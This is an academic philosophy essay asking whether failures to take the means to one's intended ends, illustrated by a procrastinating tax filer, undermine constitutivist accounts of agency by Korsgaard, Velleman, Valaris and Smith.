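# Failing to take the means to one's ends: what human and language-model incoherence shows about constitutivism

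## What means-end coherence is and what constitutivists claim about it

Means-end coherence is a fit between what a person intends to bring about and the steps they intend to take towards it. For example, Mara intends to file her tax return tonight, but a form is missing. She believes that she will file only if she decides now to look for it, and she stays on the sofa without deciding to look. Nobody is stopping her, and as far as she can tell, she has not given up on filing.

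Philosophers call this means-end incoherence, or instrumental irrationality, and they disagree about what has gone wrong in it. Some of them, the constitutivists, think that agents are required to take the means to their ends because doing so, at least to some extent, is part of being an agent. Mara's case is awkward for their view if she really still intends to file.

### The conditions one by one

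An end, in this debate, is something a person intends to bring about, not something she merely wishes for. Mara is means-end incoherent if four things are true of her at the same moment:

1. She intends to file tonight.
2. She believes that she will file only if she looks for the form.
3. She believes that she will look only if she now intends to.
4. She does not intend to look.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) combines the two beliefs into a single belief that the person will reach the end only if she now intends the means. John Broome keeps them separate and attaches the same time *t* to every attitude in his formula, which Núñez quotes in full in *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (2020). John Brunero gives the usual short version, which leaves out the time: if one intends to X, and believes one will X only if one intends to Y, rationality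 requires that one intend to Y. Changing any one of the four conditions would clear Mara of means-end incoherence, though not necessarily of other faults.

Suppose first that she would merely like the return to be done, as she would like to speak Italian. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, holds that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to ends one merely happens to desire. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, mentions several reasons people don't pursue what they desire, including laziness, diffidence, wanting something else more and seeing no chance of success. The line between an intention and something weaker is not always sharp, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, refuses to steal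 it, and still thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Is he irrational if he intends to arrive on time? The suggested answer is that he may have arriving on time as a goal or aim but may not intend it. This preserves the condition, but it uses "intend" more narrowly than ordinary speech does.

Suppose Mara could also download a copy of the form. She is then not incoherent if she doesn't intend to search the drawers, since she may be about to download it. But if she believes she must choose one or the other now, and chooses neither, she is incoherent again, because "search or download" has become the necessary means. Her incoherence depends on what she believes, whether or not it is true. She would still be incoherent if the tax office did not need the form but she thought it did. For this reason, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard amends Kant's formula for willing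 an end, replacing the means that are indispensably necessary with the means the person believes necessary.

Philosophers added the third condition because of some odd examples. In one of Broome's, which Núñez repeats, a man intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes he must wake at six to do it. He need not intend to wake at six, because his neighbour's donkey brays at that hour every morning. Broome, following Frances Kamm, also gives an example involving an action, which answers the objection that waking is something that happens to a person and that the rule should cover only actions. A doctor intends to relieve one patient's pain with a dose of morphine that she believes will kill him as a side effect. She also intends to admit a new patient, and believes she can do that only by killing an existing one, since the beds are full. She need not intend to kill a patient, because she expects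 to do it anyway by giving the morphine. Mara would be in a similar position if she were about to empty the hall cupboard to look for her passport and expected to uncover the form in the process.

The word "now" also matters. If it is six o'clock, the search takes ten minutes and Mara trusts herself to decide after supper, she is not yet incoherent. Likewise, a new doctoral student who intends to earn the degree need not already intend to hand in the final paperwork.

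Suppose Mara does decide to look, but then falls asleep in the chair. She was coherent under the four conditions, because her intentions fitted together and she failed only to carry one out. Some philosophers, including Sergio Tenenbaum, build their theory around intentional actions instead of intentions, and they would have to judge this case separately. The condition about the missing intention can also be worded in two ways: the person does *not* intend the means, or, more restrictively, she *refuses* to. If the question of looking has not occurred to Mara this evening, only the first wording applies to her.

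Finally, the attitudes have to coexist. If at breakfast Mara intended to file, but she dropped the idea at lunch and noticed the missing form at dinner, her attitudes never clashed.

### Why strict cases may be rare

Opportunities to meet all the conditions for this kind of incoherence may be very rare, an observation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Raz. His argument is mostly about time. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) describes having decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight. The visit is two hours off, the journey takes an hour at most, and he has not yet formed any intention about going by underground, bus, taxi or on foot. He is not being irrational. The gap can be far longer. Someone can intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and drop the plan after ten, without ever having intended a step towards it and without any irrationality.

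Raz's most interesting case is a smoker who has failed to quit twice. The smoker now believes he can quit only by stopping completely as soon as he adopts the plan. He has not adopted it yet and is still building up his resolve. Raz says that even this man is not yet irrational, because building up resolve first can be useful or even essential. Raz also does not think there is always a definite point at which a person goes from having conclusive reason not to form the intention to having conclusive reason to form it.

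Strict incoherence arises at the last moment, when the agent can no longer put off intending the means. The smoker believes the plan is the only way to quit, but he need not believe that he will never quit unless he adopts it this minute. Mara, however, has no time left this evening. Neither does the man in another of Broome's examples, who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go out through the window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him.

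"Very rare" may be too strong, since people often face deadlines. But a deadline yields a strict case only when the person believes, at the time, that this is the last moment to act, and a procrastinator can keep believing that there are a few minutes left. So the fact that a person intended to file and didn't is weak evidence of means-end incoherence, because it doesn't show what she believed, or whether she still intended to file, when time ran out.

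### Other people on the sofa

From across the room, the incoherent Mara looks just like several people whose failures are different.

One of them does not know that a form is missing. She will miss the deadline too, but it is not incoherent to lack an intention to take a means one is unaware of. Another knows about the form but is unable to get it, because it is in a locked office across town or because she searches all evening without finding it. Raz makes the same point about people who fumble, drop things and mix up left and right. These failings may well keep them from their ends, but do not make them irrational.

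A third person changed her mind at a quarter past eleven and decided to pay the penalty and file next week. Giving up the end removes the incoherence as completely as deciding to look would have. This case is the hardest to tell apart from Mara's, since people can give up an end without noticing. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has pointed out that a failure to take the means may come from an unconscious realization that one should not take them. Raz accepts this but distinguishes two kinds of case. Sometimes the person really has abandoned the end, only half aware of it, and is not irrational. In other cases she is torn, unwilling either to drop the end or to pursue it, and that is irrational however much sympathy she deserves. On the strict view, someone who does not take the means she believes necessary does not really have the end, so defenders of that view would count Mara among those who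 have abandoned it.

Acting against one's own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will, often accompanies means-end incoherence, but either can occur without the other. If Mara thinks she ought to file tonight but never forms the intention, she goes against her judgment but is not means-end incoherent, because filing is not yet her end. If she thinks she ought to go to bed but intends to file and gets up to search the drawers, she goes against her judgment while being means-end coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which a woman knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is a necessary means. Both failures occur in Raz's example of a teacher who cares about teaching well and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential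 to it, but out of weakness does not write them.

### What constitutivists claim

Constitutivism is the view that certain norms bind agents because being subject to them, or following them to some extent, is part of what agency is. The standard comparison is with chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, so the nature of the game is enough to explain why players must follow the rule about rooks. Someone who leaves her king open to an easy checkmate is still playing, but badly. Luca Ferrero uses this comparison in his entry for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) but finds two weaknesses in it. The rules of chess are written down, whereas the supposed norms of agency have to be derived. A chess player can also stop playing, so the rules have authority over her only if she has some other reason to play.

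Korsgaard's constitutivism is ambitious on both counts. She holds that the main function of action is to unify the agent as the author of what she does, since otherwise there would only be competing impulses. Because human beings can step back from their impulses, they have to choose principles that settle which impulses count as reasons. Genuine reasons, she argues, have to be acceptable to all other rational agents, so the principles must be ones that a person could will as universal laws. This is Kant's categorical imperative, from which she derives morality. She also argues that nobody can opt out of agency, because acting is our "plight". In a well-known objection, David Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but outside the norms of agency, who asks why she should be an agent at all. Constitutivists mostly answer that only an agent can raise this question.

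The modest version names only one norm, to take the means to one's ends, and derives no morality from it. If Mara is incoherent, the modest constitutivist finds fault with her as an agent but takes no position on whether people owe their taxes. "Modest" here describes the content of the norm, whereas Ferrero uses the word for a view that gives up on unconditional authority. But a thin idea of agency as the pursuit of ends does not always lead to a modest conclusion. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics lists Michael Smith both among those who start from a merely instrumental conception of agency and among those who think morality follows from the nature of agency.

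Enoch challenges the authority of such norms, whatever they turn out to be. Mara raises a prior question, whether coherence is part of pursuing ends at all. The chess comparison does not settle this, because taking the means might be like following the rule for rooks, which nobody can break and still be playing, or like guarding the king, which a player can neglect and still be playing.

### Three meanings of "partial"

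On the graded view, agents can be more or less coherent and still be agents. Constitutivists who hold this view need a sense in which coherence can be partial, and there are at least three.

The claim that agency requires means-end coherence can mean that an agent must be coherent on some occasions. Mara could meet this requirement if she tracked down every missing form for nine years and stayed on the sofa in the tenth. As Raz says, a person may be irrational on a single occasion even though the capacity involved works properly most of the time. Korsgaard says that a person who *always* lets timidity, idleness or depression derail her never really wills an end and does not exist as an agent. Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver reply that this gives people a reason not to fail too often, but no reason to be coherent on any particular occasion.

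It can also mean coherence in some areas of life. Mara may always take the necessary steps at work but often fail to with her own paperwork, and an average over everything she does would hide that difference. Whether someone counts as coherent also depends on how many of their attitudes one considers. Suppose a man wants health above all, but out of habit intends to smoke and so intends to light up. His attitudes are coherent locally, since lighting up is a means to smoking, but they clash globally because smoking conflicts with what he wants most.

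It can also mean that a single act is coherent to some extent, as when Mara gets up, opens one drawer, shuts it and sits down again. The four conditions don't allow for degrees within one act, since at any given moment she either intends to look or does not. Any such degrees would have to come from something else, such as how much effort she makes or how torn she is.

These meanings lead to different conclusions about Mara's evening. If agency requires coherence only on most occasions, she can spend one night on the sofa and still be an agent. If every pursuit must contain some coherence of its own, then something about her tonight must already be directed at getting the return filed, or she is not pursuing that end. If she is pursuing it and is still incoherent, constitutivists need to explain in what sense pursuit requires coherence.

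## The strict view that a missing means shows a missing end

One way out is the strict view, on which Mara is not pursuing the end at all. If she is still on the sofa at ten to midnight, she does not intend to file. Taking the means would then be a condition of having an end, just as following the rule for rooks is a condition of playing chess.

Most people can remember intending to do something and shirking a step it required, so the view needs a good argument. There are two, and the older is Kant's.

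### What willing an end already includes

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means to it that are in his power. He called this an analytic proposition, meaning that the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". If Kant is right, we don't need to survey people to find out whether someone who wills an end also wills the means to it.

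Kant's reason is that willing something involves thinking of oneself as its cause. A woman can wish for a path free of snow without imagining herself doing anything about it. But if she wills that the path be clear, she thinks of the clear path as something she will produce, and so thinks of herself as using some means. If she then learns that only a shovel will do, Kant holds that thinking of the clear path as something she will produce by shovelling is the same as thinking of herself as shovelling to produce it, so no further act of will is left for her to perform. In a passage that Kong quotes in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012), Korsgaard likewise says that to will an end, and not just wish for it, is to set yourself to be its cause, which is to set yourself to take the available means.

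Kant's sentence also says, in brackets, that the person wills the means "in so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Most commentators read this as a concession that people who are not fully rational sometimes will an end without willing the means. They take Kant to be describing a fully rational person and telling the rest of us what we ought to do. Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, instead takes the condition to be about knowledge, because Kant holds that we use reason to work out which means lead to which ends. On this reading, a person who does not know the means can will the end without willing them, but once she knows them, she either wills them or no longer wills the end.

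Lee admits that nearly everyone else reads Kant the other way. But the strict view needs only the claim to be true, whether or not Kant held it, and Lee also argues that it is true. We can understand a man who says that he wants to build muscle and knows that this takes exercise, but is too lazy to do any. If he says instead that he *shall* build muscle, but shall not exercise, it is hard to know what attitude to credit him with. Willing must involve some commitment that wanting lacks, and Lee thinks the man who says he shall build muscle but shall not exercise has shown that he hasn't made it.

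The argument so far has a gap. Perhaps Mara, in intending to file, intends to do whatever filing requires. Even if she believes that filing requires searching the drawers, it does not obviously follow that she intends to search them, because intentions do not generally carry over from one description of an act to another. Finlay gives an example in *Against All Reason?*. A man turns on the light so that he can see the kitten on the floor and avoid stepping on it. He knows that this will also startle the fish, but he does not intend to startle the fish, although he believes that startling the fish and turning on the light are the same action.

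Finlay answers that an intention works like automatic targeting, in that it disposes a person to keep adjusting his deliberation towards one result as circumstances change. If the bulb is dead, the man will look for a torch rather than tap on the fish tank, because startling the fish plays no part in getting him to see the kitten. As long as he believes that turning on the light is what will let him see it, his efforts to do whatever is necessary for seeing the kitten just are efforts to turn on the light. By the same reasoning, if Mara still intends to file and still believes that only a search will do, she already intends to search.

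### Why another desire does not help

A critic could reply that Kant and Finlay use "will" and "intend" in senses that already guarantee the conclusion. The other argument for the strict view starts from ordinary desires and beliefs, and concerns what else a person would need in order to act on them. James Dreier and Peter Railton each published a version in 1997, and both drew on a short fable by Lewis Carroll.

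In Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts it and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then the conclusion is true, and so on without end. The Tortoise lacks the readiness to draw a conclusion from his premises, and no further premise can supply it.

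The practical version replaces premises with desires:

1. Otto wants to be warmer and believes that shutting the window would make him warmer. Nothing in him stirs towards the window.
2. Suppose that what he lacks is a desire to take the means to his ends, and give him that desire.
3. Shutting the window would now get him two things he wants, since he would be warmer and he would have taken a means to one of his ends. But Otto's trouble was that wanting something and seeing how to get it did not move him. He now has one more thing he wants and can see how to get.
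4. Give him a further desire, to act on his desire to take the means, and he will be in the same position with three desires. A fourth will do no better.

Making the desires stronger does not help, because Otto's problem was not that his desires were too weak. The desire in step 2 could perhaps move him directly, without his having to see the window as a means to satisfying it. But then what we call a desire would be the readiness to take means, because it would not work as his other desires do.

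Dreier's own target is a rule he calls M/E (for "means/ends"). Roughly, it requires anyone who desires something, and believes a certain act will bring it about, to do that act. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, points out that an agent need not acknowledge this rule, and need only be motivated to act as it requires. Plenty of people take means to their ends without having any views about instrumental rationality, and presumably all cats do too. Acknowledging the rule would not get Otto out of the draught anyway, since it would only give him a belief about what he ought to do.

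The regress therefore gives good support to the claim that the readiness to take means cannot be one more desire. An agent must already have this readiness for any desire to lead, through a belief about means, to an action. This helps the strict view, because if an end is something an agent sets out to bring about, and no additional desire could make Otto set out, then the readiness to take means has to come with having ends.

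But the regress only starts if the failure is general. No combination of desire and belief moves Otto, so every new desire is useless to him. Suppose instead that at half past eleven Mara bets her sister fifty pounds that she will file by midnight, and the thought of losing the money gets her off the sofa. The added desire could move her because she generally goes after what she wants, even though wanting the return done had not been enough on its own. People make bets and promises of this kind to get themselves moving. So the argument shows that an agent cannot lack the readiness altogether, but not how reliable the readiness must be, or whether it may fail for one end on one evening.

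Brunero (2005) argues against both Dreier's and Railton's accounts of how the regress bears on instrumental rationality. On his own account, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means, and the regress shows only that this commitment cannot also be one of the things combined. If we add this commitment to Otto's end, so that his end becomes "be warmer and take the means to being warmer", he still has to combine this longer end with some means, which is what he was failing to do before.

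Brunero adds that this does not support instrumentalism, the view that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality. Instrumentalism does not follow even if a person can act without caring about morality but cannot act without any readiness to take means. The Tortoise lacks a similar commitment about beliefs, to combine accepting premises with accepting what follows from them, and nobody concludes from this that logic is the whole of rationality. Brunero's reading also gives the strict view less support than it may seem to, because people can have a commitment and fall short of it.

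### A norm nobody can break

Suppose the strict view is right anyway. Constitutivists must then ask whether the norm they set out to explain exists. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, contrasts traffic law with the law of gravity. Driving on the left on Route 66 does not show that American traffic law is false, whereas a piece of fruit that fell too fast would show that someone had misstated the law of gravity. If Mara cannot intend to file while knowingly failing to intend the search, then the principle connecting the two intentions looks more like the law of gravity than like traffic law. It would only describe what people with ends do, without prescribing anything.

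Korsgaard (1997) stresses this point in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She holds that imperatives are for beings who may follow them or not, so it must be possible to disobey them. She argues that empiricist philosophers, who trace everything back to desire, cannot explain how the instrumental principle could guide anyone. If a person's ends are whatever she is in fact moved to pursue, she can hardly go wrong in pursuing them. Korsgaard also criticises rationalists, because they cannot explain how the principle motivates anyone. This problem is much like the trouble Otto had with acknowledging a rule.

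Korsgaard's example of disobedience is a woman who wills to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Korsgaard calls this kind of failure "true irrationality" and thinks any theory of means and ends has to leave room for it. She also argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. A modest constitutivist would have to reject this claim, since it brings in norms about which ends to have. But the objection about unbreakable norms does not depend on that claim, and it applies to the modest view as much as to Korsgaard's.

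How much possibility of error does a norm need? Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, separates three demands that are easy to run together:

- The *logical* demand is that some kind of action would violate the principle if the agent did it.
- The *weak imperatival* demand is that the agent can actually do such a thing, for whatever reason, including a mistaken belief.
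- The *strong imperatival* demand is that the agent can do it through a genuinely practical error, one that does not come from a mistake in her beliefs.

Korsgaard's roller coaster example is meant to meet the strong demand, since the woman knows that overcoming her fear means getting on. Lavin thinks the demand is too strong, because it would mean that a perfectly rational being, who always acts correctly, was not subject to any principles of reason. The demand also causes trouble for constitutivism. If being able to act consists partly in being able to follow a principle and partly in being able to violate it, then the nature of action no longer commits anyone simply to following it.

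This does not rescue the strict view, because the view does not meet even the logical demand. A norm might bind Mara even if she could never break it, just as a rule against lying could apply to someone incapable of lying, since it is clear enough what a lie would be. But if Kant's proposition is analytic, "she intends the end, believes that she must now intend the means, and does not intend them" no more describes a possible agent than "married bachelor" describes a possible person.

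A defender could fall back on a different norm, that people should take whatever means are *in fact* necessary. The woman who does not know that a form is missing violates this norm, so it meets the weak imperatival demand, but she has done nothing unreasonable. Finlay develops this problem into a dilemma by setting two tests for any supposed command of reason. The test of *reasonable expectation* requires that agents be able to see for themselves that the demand is legitimate, with no intelligible challenge left to make. The test of *possible violation* requires that they be able to act against it.

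Finlay starts from a simple rule and revises it whenever it requires something unreasonable. A rule to do whatever is a means to what one desires would require people to perform superhuman feats, to take means they have never heard of, and to take every alternative route to the same place. Restricting the rule to means a person believes necessary and possible avoids these problems. But a man who sets out to take the means and falls over because his shoelaces are tied together would still violate the rule, and a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring but can get one only by theft would be required to steal it. Finlay therefore changes the rule again, so that one must *try* to take the means or else give up the desire. This still requires too much of someone who values world peace but believes that achieving it would take the slaughter of half the world's population. He should not try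 to achieve it, but he need not stop valuing it.

Each earlier version could be violated but required too much. Under the last version, which avoids that problem, a person ought either to intend the means she believes necessary or to stop intending the end. This is close to the standard that Mara fails under the four conditions. Finlay agrees that it would be absurd to challenge it. But his own argument about intention implies that nobody can violate it, and he suspects that this is why it seems so reasonable. He concludes that there is no instrumental norm.

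The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick located the irrationality in acting against an earlier resolution without having consciously cancelled it. If Mara's resolution at breakfast settled what her end is tonight, she can obviously fail to take the means to it. Finlay replies by imagining that as a child he resolved never to make his own children eat vegetables, and never consciously took it back. He would not be irrational to tell his daughter to eat them now. This reply works well against decades-old vows but has less force against a resolution made fifteen hours ago. Even then, we would want to know whether Mara still holds it, which brings back the original question.

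### Whether Mara has dropped the end

For most of the day, while there was still time to put off the search, Mara may have intended to file. The strict view requires only that she stopped intending to file, at the latest, when she saw that she had to decide on the search now and did not decide on it. The strict reply is therefore stronger than it needs to be if it says that she never intended to file.

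Finlay argues for this view with the example of a smoker. An ordinary smoker who gives in is not a counterexample, because he can smoke one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow. So Finlay considers a smoker who resolves never to smoke again after a certain moment, and then lights up. Finlay cannot imagine him doing this while still intending never to smoke after that moment, but easily thinks of other explanations: the man has given up his end, has replaced it ("this will be the last"), or is telling himself that the moment has not yet arrived in the Pacific time zone. He may still wish that he had quit. Likewise, the woman walking away from the roller coaster no longer seems resolved to ride it. Finlay adds that when strong emotion doesn't make people abandon an end, it often makes them lose sight of what the end requires, which is a failure of belief.

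These things do happen, and they probably explain many supposed cases of means-end incoherence. But the fact that every case could be explained in another way doesn't show that the other explanation is always correct. Suppose that at ten to midnight Mara has the tax website open. Her sister rings, and Mara says she can't talk because she is filing, but then she goes on sitting there. Refusing the call makes sense as a step towards filing, and much less sense if she has given up on filing. A defender of the strict view can reply that she is keeping up appearances, even to herself, or that she doesn't quite believe the search has to start now. Either may be true, but nothing she has done suggests either, and the only reason to insist that one of them must be true is that the strict view allows no other possibility.

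Or suppose that her flatmate finds the form at five to midnight and drops it in her lap, and Mara fills it in at once without stopping to consider whether to file after all. On the strict view, she had lost the end and has now formed it again. It seems simpler to say that she had it all along. This is not decisive, because people do take up new ends when they suddenly become easy, as when someone is handed a free drink and decides to have it. But the strict view does commit its defenders to an intention that comes and goes depending on whether Mara takes each necessary step, even when the rest of what she does stays the same.

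The reply also changes what is wrong with Mara. If she has dropped the end, she has no instrumental fault, and her sister would be mistaken to accuse her of not doing what her own plan requires. She may still be fickle, or be deceiving herself about what she intends. Lee notes that his reading also leaves room for akrasia, since she can judge that she ought to file without willing it. But the modest constitutivist wanted to say that she has failed a standard that comes with having an end, and on the strict view nobody ever fails that standard.

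### A readiness that can misfire

A weaker reply keeps part of Kant's claim by holding that having an end requires only a disposition to take the means one believes necessary. A disposition can fail to take effect on a given occasion. A match is disposed to light when struck, but it may not light if it is damp. Similarly, Mara may be disposed to do what filing requires but be too tired to do it tonight. She still intends to file, so she is incoherent in not taking the means.

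The regress fits this reply at least as well as it fits the strict view, because Otto needed only some readiness that was not another desire. Finlay's own account of intention is also compatible with the reply. He describes intentions as involving *dispositions* to track a result in deliberation, and then concludes that a person's efforts will "of necessity" track the means. That follows only if the disposition never fails. If it can fail, the man with the kitten will normally form the intention to turn on the light, but he may occasionally stand in the dark intending to see the kitten without forming it. Finlay could answer that the man's intention to see the kitten has then lapsed, but he would need a further reason for saying so, since the targeting account does not by itself provide one.

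So the weaker reply passes the test of possible violation, and it can be put in the one formulation that Finlay thought reasonable. But a tendency can fail to operate without anything having gone wrong that deserves criticism, as when a match doesn't light. If Mara's readiness to take means is only a regular tendency, then her evening on the sofa is an exception to it, and it is not clear why anyone should criticise her for that.

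Fix's account of capacities is one way to fill this gap. He distinguishes a capacity, such as the ability to walk, from what he calls a vulnerability, such as being liable to be blown up by a bomb. Only a capacity can be exercised well or badly. What a capacity is for also determines what counts as exercising it correctly. Someone adding 36 and 18 ought to reach 54, and someone dividing 36 by 18 ought to reach 2, so someone who is adding and reaches 2 has made an error in addition. According to Fix, acting is a capacity that includes taking sufficient means to one's ends, so failing to take them is an error by the standard of what the person is already doing.

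This also lets Fix answer Lavin's worry about a capacity that would consist partly in following a principle and partly in violating it. He thinks the worry arises from treating violation as a second activity, alongside compliance, that requires its own ability. Someone who gets a sum wrong is imperfectly using her ability to add, not exercising a special ability to get sums wrong. Likewise, Mara could fail her own ends without having a power to defy them.

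If this is right, people can break a constitutive norm. But the account needs a limit, or we could credit anyone with a readiness that happens to fail whenever it matters. What Mara does on other evenings, or when the form is lying on the table, bears on whether she has this readiness. Neither the regress nor the idea of a capacity determines how often she must succeed to have it.

### A system that never takes means

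The strict view is most convincing about something that never takes means. Suppose a system announces goals and correctly lists the steps each one requires, but never selects any of those steps, even easy ones, for any goal. It is in Otto's position. On the strict view, it has no ends, and its announcements are just sentences about ends. The weaker reply also implies that it has no ends, since it shows no sign of a disposition that might be misfiring.

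The strict view concerns what an agent intends, not what it manages to do, so failed attempts do not show that an agent never takes means. Finlay mentions a creature that does not know it has lost a limb and still tries to move it. The attempt fails, but the creature has willed the means. A system whose commands never reached the machinery they were supposed to control would be in a similar position. Before denying that such a system has ends, one would have to know whether it had a step available and, if so, whether it selected that step.

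Fix would reject the system for another reason. In his sense of "capacity", only organisms have capacities, and everything else has only vulnerabilities. On his account, then, a machine could not have the capacity to act even if it took every means perfectly. Anyone who treats a machine's behaviour as evidence for or against its having ends therefore needs a broader notion of disposition than his, and a new explanation of why the machine's misfires are errors.

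On the strict view, while Mara stays on the sofa, neither she nor the system has the end they appear to have. They differ only in what happens at other times, when Mara pays her rent, catches her trains and has filed nine returns out of ten. The strict view implies that she had the end nine times and lost it on the tenth, while the weaker reply allows that she may have had it all ten times. Anyone who says she did needs to explain how many more returns she could miss before that stopped being true.

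## The graded view that agents meet the standard more or less well

On the graded view, Mara could miss several more returns and still have had the end of filing each time. An evening on the sofa only makes her a worse agent. Most people probably think of their own lapses this way. Defenders of the view need to explain how a standard can belong to a kind of thing whose members can fall short of it.

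### A leaking house is still a house

Constitutivists usually explain this with houses. A house is for sheltering people, and this purpose helps to settle both what a house is and what makes one good. A house with a leaking roof is a worse house because it shelters people less well, whereas letting water through doesn't make a colander worse. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, gives the general principle that a thing is good or bad as a member of its kind according to how well it meets the standards that make up the kind or performs the kind's function.

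A house can also be a poor status symbol or an eyesore on its street, but those standards are external, since they depend on what people want from a house besides shelter. If means-end coherence is a standard that comes with being an agent, Mara's sister doesn't have to assume that anyone ought to file tax returns in order to fault her for not looking for the form.

Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, quotes Paul Katsafanas comparing a plywood shack in the forest, which will rot away in a few years, with a stone house that will last for centuries. Katsafanas thinks that the same standards apply to both, and that the shack meets them well enough to count as a house. The example leaves open whether meeting the standards is what makes the shack a house. Perhaps it is a house because somebody built it to live in. The shack is a house on either explanation, but the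 two may have different implications for whether a ruin that no longer shelters anyone is still a house.

Defenders of the graded view disagree in a similar way about three questions. The first is whether agency itself comes in degrees or agents only exercise it more or less well. The second is whether there is a minimum below which a thing is not an agent. The third is whether that minimum requires actually meeting the standard, tending to meet it, or only being answerable to it, as a chess player is answerable to a rule even while she is breaking it.

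### Four accounts of the standard

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) relies heavily on an analogy between an agent and a house. Cracks in the walls make a house worse at keeping out the weather, and enough of them reduce it to a heap of boards, plaster and bricks. An agent can also fall apart if she fails to unify her competing impulses. Korsgaard's earlier *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) argues that an action is good if the person deliberates and chooses in a way that unifies her. A defective action unifies her less, but she is still acting because this unity "admits of degrees", a phrase that Pauer-Studer (2017) quotes in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*.

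For Korsgaard, agency itself seems to come in degrees. Lindeman doubts that this is the best version of the view but thinks it may be Korsgaard's own. There is also a minimum, since a person who fell apart completely would be like the heap of bricks. Readers differ over what the minimum requires. Lindeman takes Korsgaard to require some actual conformity to the norms. Paakkunainen mentions dispositions to follow the norms, which an agent must show at least to some degree. In a review of the book, Garnett says that on Korsgaard's view anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles, which requires no success. Korsgaard's wording elsewhere allows more than one reading, since she says that an object must meet its standards "or at least aspire to meet them". Mara's other evenings are enough for her to meet the minimum on the first two readings. Whether she meets it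 tonight on the third depends on whether she is trying to do anything.

J. David Velleman thinks that every action involves a drive to understand what one is doing, which operates alongside the person's other desires and favours options that make sense to her. One of his examples comes from Freud, who knocked an inkstand off his desk and realised afterwards that he had wanted a new one and expected his sister to buy it for him. A desire and a belief caused the movement, but Velleman does not count it as an action. For it to be one, Freud would have had to hold back until he knew what he was up to, and then act partly because he knew.

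Once this drive is at work, an action can serve it well or badly. It is served badly, for example, when people act so far out of character that they wonder what they are doing. So Velleman grades how well people exercise their agency, but he treats the drive itself as either at work in a piece of behaviour or not. The minimum he requires for agency looks like a tendency. Lindeman argues that it also includes some success, because anyone whose behaviour is guided by an explanation of what she is doing already partly understands it. This seems right about single actions, but it does not tell us how much success an agent needs overall, since Freud was still an agent when he knocked over an inkstand without knowing why.

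Self-understanding is also not the same as taking the means to one's ends, though the two often go together. Mara would find it hard to say what she is doing on the sofa at ten to midnight, because she is not filing her tax return and, if she still intends to file it, she has not given up either. But she could understand herself perfectly well as a hopeless procrastinator, and that would not make her any more coherent. A modest constitutivist can borrow the structure of Velleman's view but needs an aim other than self-understanding.

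Markos Valaris grounds the means-end norm itself in agency, to explain why people should take the means even to ends they have decisive reason not to pursue. A burglar who can't be bothered to bring the crowbar he needs is a bad burglar, even though he had no good reason to bring it. Valaris answers that the norm doesn't depend on having good reason to take the means, because following it is part of exercising one's agency well. Acting intentionally is a way of getting things done. Someone who is filing a tax return will eventually have filed it unless something goes wrong, and if she leaves out a required step, something has gone wrong by the standard of what she is already doing.

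For Valaris, a person is writing a paper only if she is committed to getting it written. Someone who reads papers and takes notes without any thought of whether she will ever complete one herself does not meet this minimum, so she does not count as writing a paper, even badly. The minimum is closer to a tendency than to success, and it applies to one action at a time. An action that meets it can go well or badly, but nothing in the account makes the person more or less of an agent.

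The account suits ends that a person can complete, such as filing a return, better than ends like staying healthy, which nobody ever finishes. It also seems to concern the means that are *in fact* necessary, so the woman who doesn't know that a form is missing would also fail to meet its standard. Neither point affects Mara much, but it does matter whether she has started. If the tax website is open, she may already be filing, and doing it badly. If she only intends to file, the norm must extend from doing to intending for Valaris's account to cover her. He holds that it does, because intentions exist to serve action.

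Michael Smith thinks that the function of agents is to realize their desires. According to Paakkunainen, Smith holds that to do this as well as possible, an agent needs the capacity to form true beliefs about means reliably in a range of circumstances, and the capacity to be instrumentally rational both locally and globally. An agent who has and fully uses these capacities is a better agent than one who does not. Smith adds that the best agents have certain desires, such as the desire to help and not harm, which dispose them towards moral action. A modest constitutivist can require the capacities without requiring these desires.

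On Smith's view, how well an agent performs its function is a matter of degree. It is less clear whether there is a minimum for being an agent at all. A blocked filter is still a filter, so perhaps a thing can have the function of realizing desires and never realize any. But it would be hard to call something a desire-realizer if it had none of the capacities Smith lists. Lindeman reads him as requiring agents to have the ideal agent's qualities at least partly. The minimum would then depend on what an agent is able and disposed to do. Mara easily meets it, because she knows what the means is and takes such steps at work every day, though tonight she is not using a capacity she has.

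### Whether breaking the norm unmakes the agent

All four accounts face the problem of bad action. If following a norm makes something an agent, then breaking the norm should make it stop being one. Peter Railton, whom Lindeman quotes, compares this to a chemist finding that the metal in her sample tray has atomic number 82. She has found a different metal, not defective gold. If taking the means to one's ends defines agency as atomic number 79 defines gold, then anything we took for an incoherent agent is not an agent.

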